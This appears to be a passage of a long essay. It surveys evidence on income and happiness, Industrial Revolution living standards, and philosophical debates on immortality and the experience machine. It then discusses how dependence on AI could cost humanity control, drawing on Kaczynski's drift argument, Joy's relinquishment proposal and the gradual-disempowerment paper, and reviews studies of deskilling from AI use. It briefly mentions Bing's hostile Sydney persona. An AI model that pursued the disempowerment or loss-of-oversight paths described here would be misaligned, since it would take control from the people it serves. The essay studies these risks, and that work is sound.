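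The popular claim that money stops mattering at $75,000 a year comes from a 2010 study by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and the economist Angus Deaton. Matthew Killingsworth later prompted 33,391 working Americans on their phones, usually three times a day for several weeks, to report how they felt. He found that average happiness kept rising well beyond $200,000. Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data together, with Barbara Mellers as referee. Their 2023 paper, *Income and emotional well-being*, concluded that the levelling-off is real, but only for the least happy 15 to 20% of people. In that group, people with higher incomes were less miserable up to about $100,000, but beyond that more money made almost no difference. They suggest that the remaining misery is often a kind money can't relieve, such as grief or clinical depression. The original study missed the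 continuing rise among happier people because its yes-or-no questions couldn't distinguish the fairly happy from the very happy.

In *Money and Happiness* (2024), Killingsworth later compared his sample with two groups of wealthy people and found the wealthy substantially happier. But cheerful people may be more likely to get rich, so the comparison can't show that the money caused the difference.

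Happiness may keep rising with income, but only slowly. Killingsworth and colleagues report that typical people with incomes of $250,000 score only about five points higher on a 100-point scale than typical people with incomes of $15,000. In the 2010 study, having four times the income made about as much difference to how people felt as the weekend did, and less than a third as much as a headache.

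In the Gallup data, people whose health stopped them doing things normal for their age rated their lives half a step lower than otherwise similar people. On the curve above, gaining half a step takes about three and a half times the income. Some of the gap may exist because unhappy people are more likely to report bad health, and people partly get used to disability. Even so, a cure for a disabling illness would probably do more for someone in a rich country than a large raise.

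### How long people waited after the Industrial Revolution

The Industrial Revolution eventually made ordinary people much richer and healthier, but many of those who lived through it gained little. In *Engels' Pause* (2009), Robert Allen estimated that output per British worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while wages, adjusted for inflation, rose by only 12%. Owners of capital received most of the difference. Between 1840 and 1900, wages more than doubled and grew faster than output.

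Historians disagree about how much living standards rose. In 1983, Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that real wages nearly doubled between 1820 and 1850. In 1998, Charles Feinstein used better price data and concluded that working-class living standards had improved by less than 15% between the 1780s and the 1850s. Some people also became poorer while the average rose. Hand-loom weavers were well paid around 1800, but their earnings fell by more than half over the next few decades as newcomers crowded into the trade and power looms undercut them.

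Adult height is a check on the wage figures, because children who eat badly or are often ill grow into shorter adults. Roderick Floud, Kenneth Wachter and Annabel Gregory used military records and found that British men born around 1850 were shorter than those born in the 1820s. These records may mislead, because soldiers were volunteers. Howard Bodenhorn, Timothy Guinnane and Thomas Mroz have argued that as civilian wages rose, tall and healthy men found better jobs, so recruits could have become shorter even if the population did not.

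Life expectancy at birth in England rose from about 36 years in the 1780s to about 40 in the 1840s, then hardly changed until the 1870s. But Simon Szreter and Graham Mooney estimated that life expectancy in the big industrial cities fell from about 35 in the 1820s to 29 in the 1830s, as people crowded into streets without sewers or clean water. Those cities became healthier only after their councils spent heavily on both.

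Machines were only one cause of the delay. Britain was at war with France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, food was expensive, and the population roughly doubled in sixty years. Without the new industries, wages might well have fallen. But the delay shows that a technology can make a country richer for two generations before most of its people notice much improvement.

AI could spread its benefits faster than steam did, since people could get good medical advice on a phone without waiting for infrastructure like sewers to be built. But factory owners needed Victorian workers, which eventually helped those workers win higher wages and the vote, and later workers may not have that advantage.

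### Would a very long life become tedious?

Extra years are worth most if people spend them in good health. Armin Garmany and Andre Terzic (2024) estimated that people worldwide live for an average of 9.6 years with disease or disability, and Americans for 12.4. Drugs that kept people alive without slowing their decline would add to those years of poor health, while drugs that slowed ageing, as Amodei and Kurzweil hope, could add healthy years.

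The philosopher Bernard Williams thought that even perfect health wouldn't make an endless life worth wanting. In "The Makropulos Case" (1973), he discusses a play by Karel Čapek about a woman whose father gave her an elixir of life. She stopped aging at 42 and is now 342. Everything bores her, and she has become cold and indifferent to other people. In the end she refuses another dose and dies.

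Williams argues that death is bad for anyone who still has what he calls categorical desires, because it prevents those desires from being fulfilled. Categorical desires, such as wanting to finish a book or see a child grow up, give people a reason to stay alive. Other desires, such as wanting dinner, matter only if one is going to be alive anyway. Williams says an endless life would be desirable for someone only if they remained the same person and the life suited the aims they have now in wanting to survive.

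He thinks no endless life could do both. If my character stays much the same, everything that could interest someone like me will eventually have happened, and I will be bored. If my character keeps changing so that new things interest me, the later person may have aims that mean nothing to me now, and I have little reason to want her life.

In "Why Immortality Is Not So Bad", John Martin Fischer (1994) replies that many pleasures are repeatable. Someone may climb a mountain once to prove that she can and never want to do it again, but people return to good food, sex, music and prayer all their lives without tiring of them, if they leave enough time in between. Lisa Bortolotti and Yujin Nagasawa (2009) add that Makropulos suffers from chronic boredom, which some people have at thirty and which seems to depend more on a person's temperament than on how often she has done the same things.

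The claim about changing character is also open to doubt. A seven-year-old who wants to be a pirate will probably grow into an adult with no interest in piracy, yet she has good reason to want to grow up. If each change makes sense to the person going through it, we may not need to fear a long series of changes. Williams could answer that childhood leads to a settled character, while in an endless life a person's character would keep changing, with no limit to how different she might become.

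In *Death and the Afterlife*, Samuel Scheffler (2013) defends Williams's conclusion on other grounds. He argues that people value things partly because time is short. Choosing one career means giving up others, and love and courage matter as they do because people can lose each other. He thinks these values would matter much less if nobody could run out of time. But a cure for ageing wouldn't remove this pressure, because people who never aged would still die in accidents and could still lose friends or miss opportunities.

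These arguments concern an endless life, which the cures would not provide. A person who lived to Amodei's 150 would be less than half as old as Makropulos, and even Kurzweil's thousand years would be finite. Makropulos was also free to stop taking the elixir, and did. Williams thought that most people die too early. His argument would count against treatments that nobody could stop, but it gives little reason to reject ones that people could give up when they no longer wanted to go on living.

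### Pleasure and the experience machine

If boredom were the only problem with a long life, a machine might cure it by supplying endless enjoyable experiences. Nozick imagines such a machine in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Its users believe that what they experience is really happening. They choose their experiences from a catalogue and come out every two years to choose again. Nozick thought people would refuse the machine because they want to do things, not just feel as if they had. They also want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank is neither brave nor kind. Finally, they want contact with a reality deeper than anything people have made.

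In a paper published in 2014, Dan Weijers reported that 84% of the students he asked turned down a version of Nozick's offer. If hedonists are right that people refuse because they are attached to the life they already have, these answers reflect status quo bias.

Felipe De Brigard (2010) tested this explanation by reversing the story. He asked American students to imagine a stranger telling them that their whole life had been a pleasant simulation and they had been plugged in by mistake. They could forget the conversation and stay, or leave for their real life. 46% chose to stay when he said nothing about the real life, 50% when he said they were really millionaire artists living in Monaco, and 87% when he said they were really in a maximum-security prison.

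If Nozick were right about how much people value reality, more of them should have left the simulation for Monaco. But about half left a pleasant simulation for a real life they knew nothing about, which they would have had little reason to do if they cared only about pleasure. The study had only a few dozen people in each group, so the exact percentages are unreliable. Bias also might not be the only reason people stayed. Someone who has spent twenty years with her friends may not want to lose them, even after learning that they are simulated.

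Weijers tried to remove people's preference for the familiar by asking what would be best for a stranger who had already spent about half his life in a machine. Opinion then split almost evenly. This weakens Nozick's argument, because people's refusals in the original scenario are less of a judgement about reality than they seem. It doesn't vindicate hedonism, since many people still favoured the real life. Bostrom and Toby Ord proposed a "reversal test" to detect the same bias in judgements about changing human abilities.

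Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven (2018) compared Nozick's experience machine with two pills that required people to give up less. Fewer than a third of participants said they would use the machine. About half would take a pill that gave them the same kind of pleasant experiences without floating in a tank, and almost nine in ten would take one that improved how well they functioned in ordinary life. The second pill has practical advantages, so the study doesn't isolate how much people value reality. But people seem much more willing to accept technology that helps them do things in the world than technology that replaces the world with pleasant experiences.

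## Can dependence on machines cost people control of their future?

A technology that helps people can also leave them unable to do without it. Critics of the singularity call this dependence, but they use the word for four different complaints. Suppose a town hands its water supply to a computer system. One complaint is fragility, since the taps run dry if the system fails. Another is irreversibility. Once the town has sold its old pumps and its engineers have retired, it could not afford to go back. A third is subjection, since whoever controls the system can raise the price or cut off a neighbourhood that protests. The last is deskilling. Nobody in the town understands water treatment any more, which some residents might regret even if the water never failed.

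A town can have one of these problems without the others. Residents who own the system and can replace its managers may lose their skills without being in anyone's power. Fixing one problem can also make another worse. For example, a town may choose a single giant supplier that is very reliable but also very hard to resist. Experiments can measure how much skill people lose by relying on AI, but whether they lose control depends more on how they organise their society.

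### Forster's Machine

In *The Machine Stops*, Forster (1909) imagined people living alone in small underground rooms, where a worldwide Machine supplies their air, food and music and carries their conversations. The Machine breaks down slowly. The music develops strange noises, the bathwater starts to smell, and the beds stop appearing when people call for them. The inhabitants complain to a committee, then get used to each defect. Eventually the apparatus that repairs the Machine itself needs repair. Nobody can fix the Machine, because each technician understands only one small part of it. When it stops, the people underground die, though a few others still live on the surface.

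HiLobrow's *Best 1909 Adventures (7)* (2019) compares the story with the 2008 film *WALL·E*, in which machines also look after a helpless population and break down, but the people recover. Whether people can recover depends largely on whether anyone can still learn to manage without the machines, and on how long they have. In April 2025, the electricity grid of mainland Spain and Portugal collapsed within seconds. Both countries depended on it for almost everything, but engineers had restored nearly all of the supply by the next morning because they knew how to restart it.

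*Short-Term Gain, Long-Term Fragility* (2026) argues that firms replacing staff with AI are using up this kind of expertise. They save money immediately, but a firm that stops hiring beginners will eventually run out of experts, while still needing people to check and maintain what the AI produces. The paper calls this "capability debt".

The argument assumes that AI will keep needing human repairers. If machines become better at repairs too, a shortage of human experts will matter mainly when many machines fail together. That could happen if the world ran on copies of one or two models, since copies share the same faults. Governments could reduce the danger without making anyone give up the machines by requiring several independent systems, manual backups and regular drills, though these cost money.

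### The drift argument

People might also lose control to machines that work perfectly. The best-known argument for this comes from Theodore Kaczynski, a former mathematician whose bombs killed three people and injured many others over 17 years. It appears in the manifesto that he pressured American newspapers into publishing in 1995. Kurzweil quoted the passage in a 1999 book, naming its author only on the next page. Bill Joy, then chief scientist at the computer company Sun Microsystems, read it there and brought it to a much wider public. Joy (2000), in *Why the future doesn't need us*, called Kaczynski's actions murderous and criminally insane, but admitted that he saw some merit in this piece of reasoning. It runs roughly as follows:

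1. Machines will come to make better decisions than people in more and more areas.
2. Where a machine's decisions bring better results, people will let it decide.
3. As society grows more complex, the decisions that keep it running will become too difficult for people to make.
4. Turning the machines off would then amount to suicide.
5. People who can't turn the machines off have no practical choice but to accept their decisions.
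6. So the machines will be in effective control, even though nobody chose to hand over power and the machines never seized it.

The second premise is too simple. People sometimes keep a decision for themselves because they care who makes it, as they do with jury verdicts. They may also disagree about which results count as better. Competition can weaken this reluctance, though, if those who let machines decide keep beating those who don't.

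The fifth premise is weaker, because people who can't stop using something may still be able to change how they use it. By most estimates, nearly half of the world's people eat food grown with synthetic nitrogen fertiliser, so giving it up quickly would starve billions. Governments still limit how much of it farmers may spread, and where.

Kaczynski must therefore also assume that nobody could redirect the machines while they were running. Fertiliser makes no decisions, but machines that ran an economy would make many, and people might be unable to check them. But people might not need to follow every step to judge the results. A patient who knows nothing about surgery can tell whether she can walk afterwards, and if she can't, she can try another surgeon. She would lose this control if the harm took thirty years to appear, if the surgeon were her only source of information about her health,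 or if there were no other surgeon.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes a similar distinction. It defines permanent disempowerment as losing meaningful human influence and permanently losing any realistic way to regain it. Dependence doesn't necessarily lead to either loss. But a parliament could keep voting after its votes stopped mattering, so the survival of formal authority would not prove that people were still in control.

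Kaczynski thought that even if people kept control of the machines, a tiny elite would run the large systems and no longer need anyone else's work. A ruthless elite might exterminate everyone else, and a gentler one might use propaganda to reduce the birth rate until the others died out. A kind one would give them food, healthy upbringings and harmless hobbies, and would "treat" anyone who was dissatisfied. He thought people who lived like this might be happy but would have the status of domestic animals.

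This version needs fewer assumptions, because it requires only that a few people control the machines and can ignore everyone else. The machines don't have to be beyond human understanding.

### Joy's proposal and the replies to it

Drift into dependence was only part of Joy's worry. The Register's *Sun scientist Joy on the future that doesn't need us* (2000) reported that his main concern was destructive self-replication, although sensationalists seized on the Kaczynski quotation. An engineered germ or a tiny robot that copied itself could keep spreading, unlike a bomb, which explodes once. He feared that small groups could make such things with knowledge alone, without the rare materials a nuclear weapon requires.

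When Joy took his fears to Danny Hillis, a designer of supercomputers, Hillis replied that people would merge with robots gradually and would get used to it. Forster's characters also get used to foul bathwater. But people have got used to improvements too, such as anaesthetics and central heating, so their acceptance of a change is weak evidence of whether it is good.

Joy concluded that humanity should give up developing the most dangerous technologies, even if that meant limiting the pursuit of some kinds of knowledge. He called this "relinquishment". His model was the American decision to abandon biological weapons before the international convention of 1972. He wanted verification on an unprecedented scale, a code of ethics for scientists, and whistleblowers to report violations. He admitted that companies would resist, because the same research had valuable commercial uses.

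His precedent is less encouraging than he suggests. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention and then secretly ran an enormous biological weapons programme, and talks on adding inspections to the convention collapsed in 2001.

Kurzweil objected that relinquishment would sacrifice benefits, asking whether anyone should tell millions of cancer patients that researchers were cancelling their treatments because someone might misuse the technology. The law professor John McGinnis argued in 2010 that governments couldn't enforce a ban on advanced AI, since such AI would be easy to hide and has many peaceful uses. He preferred to help safer kinds of AI develop faster than other kinds. John Seely Brown and Paul Duguid accused Joy of tunnel vision for leaving out the social forces that shape how people use an invention.

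Relinquishment also does little to prevent drift. A government can ban research on an engineered plague because it can define what it is banning. Drift would come through diagnostic programs, route planners and other products that are each useful on their own, and it is hard to say which of them a government should have banned.

### How an optional technology becomes compulsory

In his second premise, Kaczynski assumes that people hand decisions to machines because they like the results. But people can also end up using a technology they wish nobody used. His manifesto gives the example of the car, which nobody needed at first. Then so many people bought cars that cities spread out, and people who would have preferred to walk to work no longer could.

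Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2025), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, found something similar with social media. They asked American college students to put a price on TikTok and Instagram, and gave them a financial reason to answer honestly. According to a summary from Brookings (2026), an American think tank, TikTok users valued four weeks of access at an average of $55 if everyone else stayed on. But the same users were willing to pay an average of $24 to have the platform switched off for their whole campus, themselves included. Counting the minority of students who didn't use TikTok, the average was $43. The results for Instagram were similar.

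The average user would lose the equivalent of $55 if she left TikTok by herself, but gain the equivalent of $24 if everyone left together. She stays because the others are there, and her staying makes it harder for them to leave. An agreement among the students to leave might not last, because users still valued access at $39 when fewer people on campus were using TikTok, so the average user would have a reason to go back. An earlier summary, also titled *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, reported that 64% of active TikTok users and 48% of active Instagram users were worse off because the platform existed.

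The experiment studied college students for four weeks, and much of a social platform's value comes from other people being on it. Many AI tools don't depend on other users in this way. A bakery that uses AI to do its accounts saves money whether or not other bakeries do the same, and its customers may get cheaper bread. The trap is more likely where people compete for position. If every applicant uses AI to improve a job application, the employer still hires only one of them, but an applicant who stops using it while the others continue will probably fall behind.

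People can escape this kind of trap if someone makes a rule for everybody, such as a school's ban on phones. The students who would pay to switch off TikTok for their whole campus would presumably welcome one. But this way out requires an institution that can enforce rules and has some reason to care what people want.

### Gradual disempowerment

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could slowly lose influence over the economy, culture and the state as machines replace them in all three, with no sudden takeover. People influence institutions deliberately when they vote, strike or choose what to buy. But institutions also serve people because they need workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and the paper argues that AI could remove that need. Kulveit and colleagues think this second source of influence is easy to overlook because nobody has ever lived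 without it.

**The economy.** People influence what the economy produces by spending money, which most of them earn in wages. In the United States, about 60% of national income goes to labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If machines replaced workers, people would have less money to spend and so less influence. Firms that kept people in charge of every decision would lose business to faster competitors. Workers and employers would also stop investing in skills they expected machines to take over, which would make replacement more likely.

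Kulveit and colleagues distinguish relative from absolute disempowerment. Suppose people receive all the income in an economy, and then their income doubles while the economy grows a hundredfold. They are richer, but they now control only 2% of spending, which is relative disempowerment. It becomes absolute if machine-run businesses bid up the price of land and energy until people can't afford food or housing. The roboticist Hans Moravec, whom Joy quotes, predicted this outcome for a completely free market, though he thought governments could tax the robot industries and support people in style, perhaps for a long while.

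**Culture.** Ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. A practice that ruined its community tended to disappear with it, which limited how harmful a culture could become. If AI systems write, recommend and repeat most of what people read, an idea can spread without doing its readers any good. Kulveit and colleagues give a small example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted an unstable, occasionally hostile personality called Sydney. Users and journalists published the conversations, and companies trained later models on text that included them. Other companies' models were easy to push into similar behaviour.

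However, the old limit on harmful customs was loose. Chinese families bound their daughters' feet for centuries, and the custom survived because their society did. Culture can badly harm people without machines, so this is probably the weakest of the paper's three accounts of what protects people today.

**The state.** Governments have needed citizens to pay taxes, staff offices and fight wars. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this need encouraged rulers to build schools and extend political rights. Even a dictator needs police officers and soldiers, who might refuse an order to shoot. A government that taxed AI companies, ran its offices with AI and policed its streets with drones would depend much less on anyone's consent. With good enough surveillance, it might also break up protests before they grew large enough to matter.

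The usual comparison is with rentier states, whose governments live mainly on income from oil or other resources. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes a tax on AI use, claims that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is untrue of Saudi Arabia and Oman, where most citizens are comfortably off by world standards but have little political power. Their situation is closer to what Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. Norway has been a major oil producer since the 1970s and is still a democracy, probably because it had strong democratic institutions before it found oil. *Position* makes a similar point about timing when it urges governments to pass the tax while they still have a reason to care about their citizens. The comparison is only partial, since oil states still need human soldiers and police.

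Kulveit and colleagues expect a loss of control in one area to spread to the others. Suppose that machines take most jobs, and voters persuade the government to tax AI companies and pay everyone an income. Citizens would then rely on the government for money, while it would no longer need their taxes or their work. If it later ignored them, they couldn't threaten to withhold either. Meanwhile, the companies could spend their profits on lobbying and advertising to get the tax reduced. Voters might then ask the government to protect them from manipulative AI content, but that would give officials more control over what voters read. Kulveit and colleagues call this shifting the burden, because each fix relies more on an institution that is itself becoming less responsive.

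People could lose control without anyone planning it, as managers use AI to cut costs, governments use it to keep up with rival countries, and lonely people talk to chatbots because they are patient. Kulveit and colleagues believe this loss could be global and permanent, which would make it an existential catastrophe. They suggest measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of important decisions, taxing AI revenue, and giving people AI representatives to argue for their interests. They regard limits on AI mostly as a way to delay the problem, because the more money a limit costs, the harder people will try to get around it. They admit that nobody has a convincing plan for stopping the process.

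Two papers disagree about where the loss of control would start. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) expects people to lose control first to teams of humans and AI assistants. If these teams are more productive and their human members let the assistants' values shape their work, a growing amount of important work will reflect values that those people would not otherwise have expressed. *Memetic Capture* (2026) argues that people would lose control of culture first, because they use the values they learn from it to govern everything else. Its main evidence is that recommendation algorithms have radicalised politics, but researchers still disagree about how large that effect is.

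### Would people let it happen?

Tom Davidson, in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, guesses that people losing control through dependence on machines is about a tenth as likely as an extreme concentration of power among a few people, or a catastrophe caused by AI systems that don't do what people intend. If the systems obey their owners, people could own shares in the machine economy and use AI to manage their investments. Politicians and executives would also have strong reasons to keep their own power. It seems that humans as a whole would lose control only if the machines disobeyed or a small group of people took over, and both are more familiar dangers.

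Defenders of the gradual scenario reply that owning something doesn't guarantee control over it. British officials still collect taxes in the name of the King, who doesn't decide how the government spends them. Savings are also a less secure source of income than wages. A worker who loses her savings can earn more money, but someone who lives entirely on dividends can lose everything in one confiscation, and only the state can protect her from that.

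The example of the monarchy also supports Davidson. English kings noticed when they were losing power. Charles I fought a civil war and was executed, and James II lost his throne to an invasion. Powerful people usually notice such threats and fight back, which makes Kaczynski's elite more plausible than a world in which nobody is in charge. An ordinary citizen might not care much about the difference, since she has lost her influence in both cases.

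Davidson also denies that handing decisions to machines must reduce human control. People are often selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and well-designed AI might carry out their wishes better than they could themselves. If an AI adviser explained a 900-page bill to a voter and told her honestly who would gain from it, she would have more influence than she does now. But if the government or a company had secretly designed the adviser to favour its own interests, she would have less. To keep her influence, she would need to be able to check the adviser and replace it.

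Davidson asks whether people couldn't simply respond to these problems as they appear. They would have to act quickly, because "gradual" here may mean only a handful of years, as Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*. If Kulveit and colleagues are right, people would also have less power to respond each year they waited.

*Why do we need social singularity?*, by the philosopher Jedlička (2026), makes the year's most developed objection, that scenarios of gradual loss of control treat the public as spectators. Kulveit and colleagues describe many feedback loops that worsen the loss and hardly any that slow it. Jedlička expects strikes, new political movements and possibly violence, in a conflict between people who depend on the AI industry and people who have lost work or status. He also expects countries to differ. The European Union protects workers more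 strongly than the United States does, and the Chinese Communist Party controls companies much more tightly, so a single worldwide loss of control is unlikely. He uses "social singularity" for an upheaval that begins because people expect superintelligent machines, possibly before any exist.

Jedlička's own examples show the limits of resistance. The Luddites, English textile workers who destroyed machines in 1811 and 1812, faced thousands of soldiers and a new law that made machine-breaking punishable by death. The soldiers were human and could have refused to help, but most obeyed. The Hollywood writers who struck in 2023 did win limits on how studios could use AI, but they were in a strong position because the studios still needed people to write scripts.

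This fits Kulveit and colleagues' account of where people's power comes from, and it suggests that the outcome they describe is avoidable. Resistance is most likely to work while employers and governments still need people. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the loss of control would be global and permanent has much less support. For that to be true, every large country would have to fail in the same way, and no later generation could regain control.

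### The case for relying on machines

People already depend on things they could not make or repair. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, a coffee drinker relies on farmers, agricultural scientists, lorry drivers and baristas, almost none of whom she will meet. If she had to provide everything for herself, she would be much poorer and would spend most of her time finding food. Someone with type 1 diabetes would soon die without manufactured insulin, but nobody thinks giving it up would make him more independent in any way worth having.

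Relying on a machine can also free people from relying on each other. Joy mentions Kurzweil's reading machine for blind people, which scanned printed pages and read them aloud. Its user could read a private letter without asking a relative to read it to her. Although she depended on a device she couldn't repair, she had more control over her life than before.

The philosopher Philip Pettit argues that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could turn cruel at any time and the slave could do nothing about it. On this view, dependence threatens freedom when someone has unchecked power over the person who depends on them. The coffee drinker is safe because she can go to another shop. But about 350 blind people who had a limited form of artificial vision from a retinal implant, the Argus II, relied on its maker, Second Sight, to support it. Around 2020, the company ran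 short of money and stopped doing so, and some users lost that vision when their devices failed. Few of them would have been freer without the implant, but they would have been much safer if another company had been able to repair it.

Specialisation also protects people by making them need each other. A farmer and a doctor each have a reason to treat the other well. People who lived on income from machines would need the machines' owners, who wouldn't need them in return. Even so, the owners might not abandon them. Pensioners no longer work, yet in rich countries they receive a large share of public spending. They have votes, savings and children, and they live among workers who expect to be old one day. No country has yet tried to protect its people in this way when hardly anyone of any age was working.

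## What does reliance on AI do to skills, judgement and relationships?

Researchers usually test whether relying on AI weakens a skill by letting people use AI for a while and then taking it away. They compare the results with the same people's earlier performance, or with the performance of people who never had the AI. In tests of doctors, schoolchildren and programmers, researchers often found a loss of skill, but its size depended heavily on how people used the AI.

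### Doctors searching for polyps

During a colonoscopy, a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The more often a doctor finds them, the less likely her patients are to develop bowel cancer later. AI systems can now draw a box on the video around anything that looks suspicious.

In late 2021, four Polish clinics started using one of these systems on some days and switching it off on others. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied the colonoscopies that doctors did without it. In the three months before the system arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of 648. The 19 doctors averaged almost 28 years' experience. Budzyń and colleagues suggest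 that people who get used to having help become less attentive when they work without it.

The clinics changed in other ways too. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the clinics take more patients from their waiting lists, and the total number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex, but not for how busy the doctors were. Even with the AI switched on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, less often than before the clinics introduced it. The doctors may have lost some skill that the AI only partly replaced, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas.

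A Norwegian trial found no lasting loss of skill among doctors who used AI in colonoscopies and then stopped. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after their use of AI. It measured how often they found a polyp at least 5 mm across. The less experienced doctors found one in 31.9% of patients before, 39.5% with the AI and 36.3% afterwards. The experienced doctors hardly changed, at 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. After adjusting for differences between patients, neither group did significantly better or worse after using AI than before. The trial could have missed a modest loss, because three of the seven less experienced doctors did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase, and because beginners would normally have improved over that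 time anyway.

Pedersen and colleagues think the two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped. If the Polish doctors had only relaxed because they were used to having help, they might have recovered their concentration once the help was gone for good. *Long-term learning and not deskilling* (2025), an editorial, describes a Japanese study that followed doctors at one hospital for three years. The study found no decline in their examinations without AI, and doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved. The team included developers of the AI system, so an independent hospital should repeat the study. Still, there is little evidence so far that AI permanently damages a skill someone has already mastered.

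### Learning with a chatbot

All the doctors had learned to find adenomas before AI arrived. Someone who uses it from the start may never learn.

*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) tested this in a Turkish high school. Nearly 1,000 pupils in about fifty classes took part in four 90-minute mathematics sessions, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Some classes practised with only their textbooks and notes. Others used a chatbot running on OpenAI's GPT-4 that gave them the answer if they asked. A third group used a version instructed to give hints but not the answer. Afterwards, everyone took a test without help.

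KQED's *Kids who use ChatGPT as a study assistant do worse on tests* reports that pupils with the ordinary chatbot solved 48% more practice problems than those without AI, but scored 17% worse on the test. Pupils with the hint-giving version solved 127% more practice problems and did about as well on the test as pupils without AI. The hints prevented the harm, but the extra success in practice didn't improve their scores. The ordinary chatbot also got about half of the problems wrong, while the researchers had given the other version the correct solutions, so some of the harm may have come from bad explanations.

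*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people solve problems on their own after using AI. In the first experiment, American adults worked through twelve fraction problems, with or without AI, and then three more without it. Those who'd had the AI solved 57% of the last three, and the others solved 74%. The comparison was unfair because the researchers had excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, and people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by asking the AI. In a second experiment, they tested everyone beforehand instead, and the gap shrank to 71% against 77%. People who'd had the AI also skipped more of the final problems in both experiments, though in the second that difference could easily have been chance. Wrong answers from the AI, GPT-5, can't explain the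 results, because the researchers gave it the solution to each problem in advance.

The session took about 15 minutes, which is too short for an adult to forget how to add fractions. The people with AI had less practice. Some may also have stopped trying because they were annoyed to lose the AI, since nobody was paid more for right answers. Liu and colleagues found a similar pattern in reading comprehension but warn against assuming that AI lowers ability in every task.

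Programmers also learned less about a new tool when they could use AI. For *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with Trio, a collection of ready-made code that none of them had used before. Half could use an AI assistant that could write complete solutions. That half scored an average of 4.15 points lower than the others on a 27-point quiz afterwards, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was widest on questions about finding errors in code. Shen and Tamkin think this is because the programmers without AI made more errors and had to fix them.

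The quiz came straight after the tasks, so it didn't measure how much either group remembered a month later. The researchers had also told everyone to work as fast as possible, which discouraged them from stopping to learn. In an earlier pilot, 35% of the programmers in the no-AI group used AI anyway, and about a quarter did so in the next pilot despite stricter warnings. Liu and colleagues asked their participants not to use outside help, but some may have used AI anyway.

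AI can also help people learn more. At Harvard, Gregory Kestin and colleagues (2025) gave 194 physics students one lesson with an AI tutor at home and another in a classroom where students worked through problems together. Half the students used the AI for the first lesson and half for the second. The typical student learned more than twice as much from the AI lesson, in less time. The researchers had given the tutor written solutions and told it to reveal one step at a time. They tested students on only two lessons, immediately after each one, and Harvard students are unusually good at studying alone.

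In Nigeria, Martín De Simone and colleagues (2025) randomly chose secondary-school pupils for six weeks of after-school English sessions, where the pupils used Microsoft's Copilot chatbot with a teacher's guidance. They then scored 0.23 standard deviations higher in English than pupils who weren't chosen, enough to move an average pupil to about the 59th percentile. The pupils who weren't chosen had no extra lessons, so the additional time and the teachers may account for part of the gain.

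Students seem to do worse when nobody supervises their use of AI. *PAUSE* (2026), which proposes a tool to help people reflect on their AI use, describes an analysis of 3.2 million student interactions with a tutoring program over ten years. After ChatGPT came out, students spent much less time on problems that a chatbot could solve, and did worse on later supervised questions about the same material. The analysis wasn't an experiment, so other changes may have contributed, but it covers a much longer period than the trials.

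### Doing the part that teaches

Whether AI harms learning seems to depend on whether the learner still does the part of the work that exercises the skill, including making mistakes and working out what went wrong. A student learning to write history essays can let AI format her footnotes and lose nothing she came to learn, but if it also chooses her argument and finds the evidence, she misses the practice she needs.

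In Liu and colleagues' second experiment, 61% of the people with AI said they had mainly used it to get answers. Those people solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, almost the same as people who never had AI. All the groups had started out about equally good at fractions.

Shen and Tamkin watched screen recordings of their programmers. Four who let the assistant write all the code finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored only 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts and wrote the code themselves took 22 minutes and scored 65%. Four who kept asking the assistant to find or fix their errors were the slowest and scored lowest, averaging 24%. Two who had the assistant write the code and then questioned it until they understood averaged 86%. These groups are too small to prove much, but the results suggest that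 people can let AI do the work and still learn if they then make the effort to understand it.

In both studies, people chose how to use the AI, so those who asked for explanations may have cared more about learning. The Turkish trial is better evidence that the kind of help matters, because the researchers randomly chose which pupils got the chatbot that withheld answers.

A chatbot that withholds answers doesn't help someone who just needs the answer, such as an accountant finishing a tax return at eight in the evening. Companies could offer both lessons and answers, but most of the people in Liu and colleagues' experiment asked directly for the answer when they could. Schools can require pupils to use a tutoring chatbot, but adults would have to choose the slower method for themselves, often while competing with colleagues who don't.

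### Trusting the machine's judgement

People who stop doing a task may also stop thinking critically about the result. Hao-Ping Lee and colleagues (2025), from Carnegie Mellon University and Microsoft, surveyed 319 people who used generative AI at work and collected 936 examples of that use. People reported less critical thinking when they were more confident in the AI, and more when they were more confident in their own ability. Many said they spent less effort on producing work and more on checking it and fitting it together.

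The survey recorded how hard people believed they had thought, so it can't show that AI made anyone worse at thinking. Not checking may also be sensible, as when someone asks a chatbot for birthday message ideas. *PAUSE* also reports a study of 666 people in which heavier AI users, especially young ones, did worse on critical thinking. But people who dislike hard thinking may be more likely to use AI in the first place.

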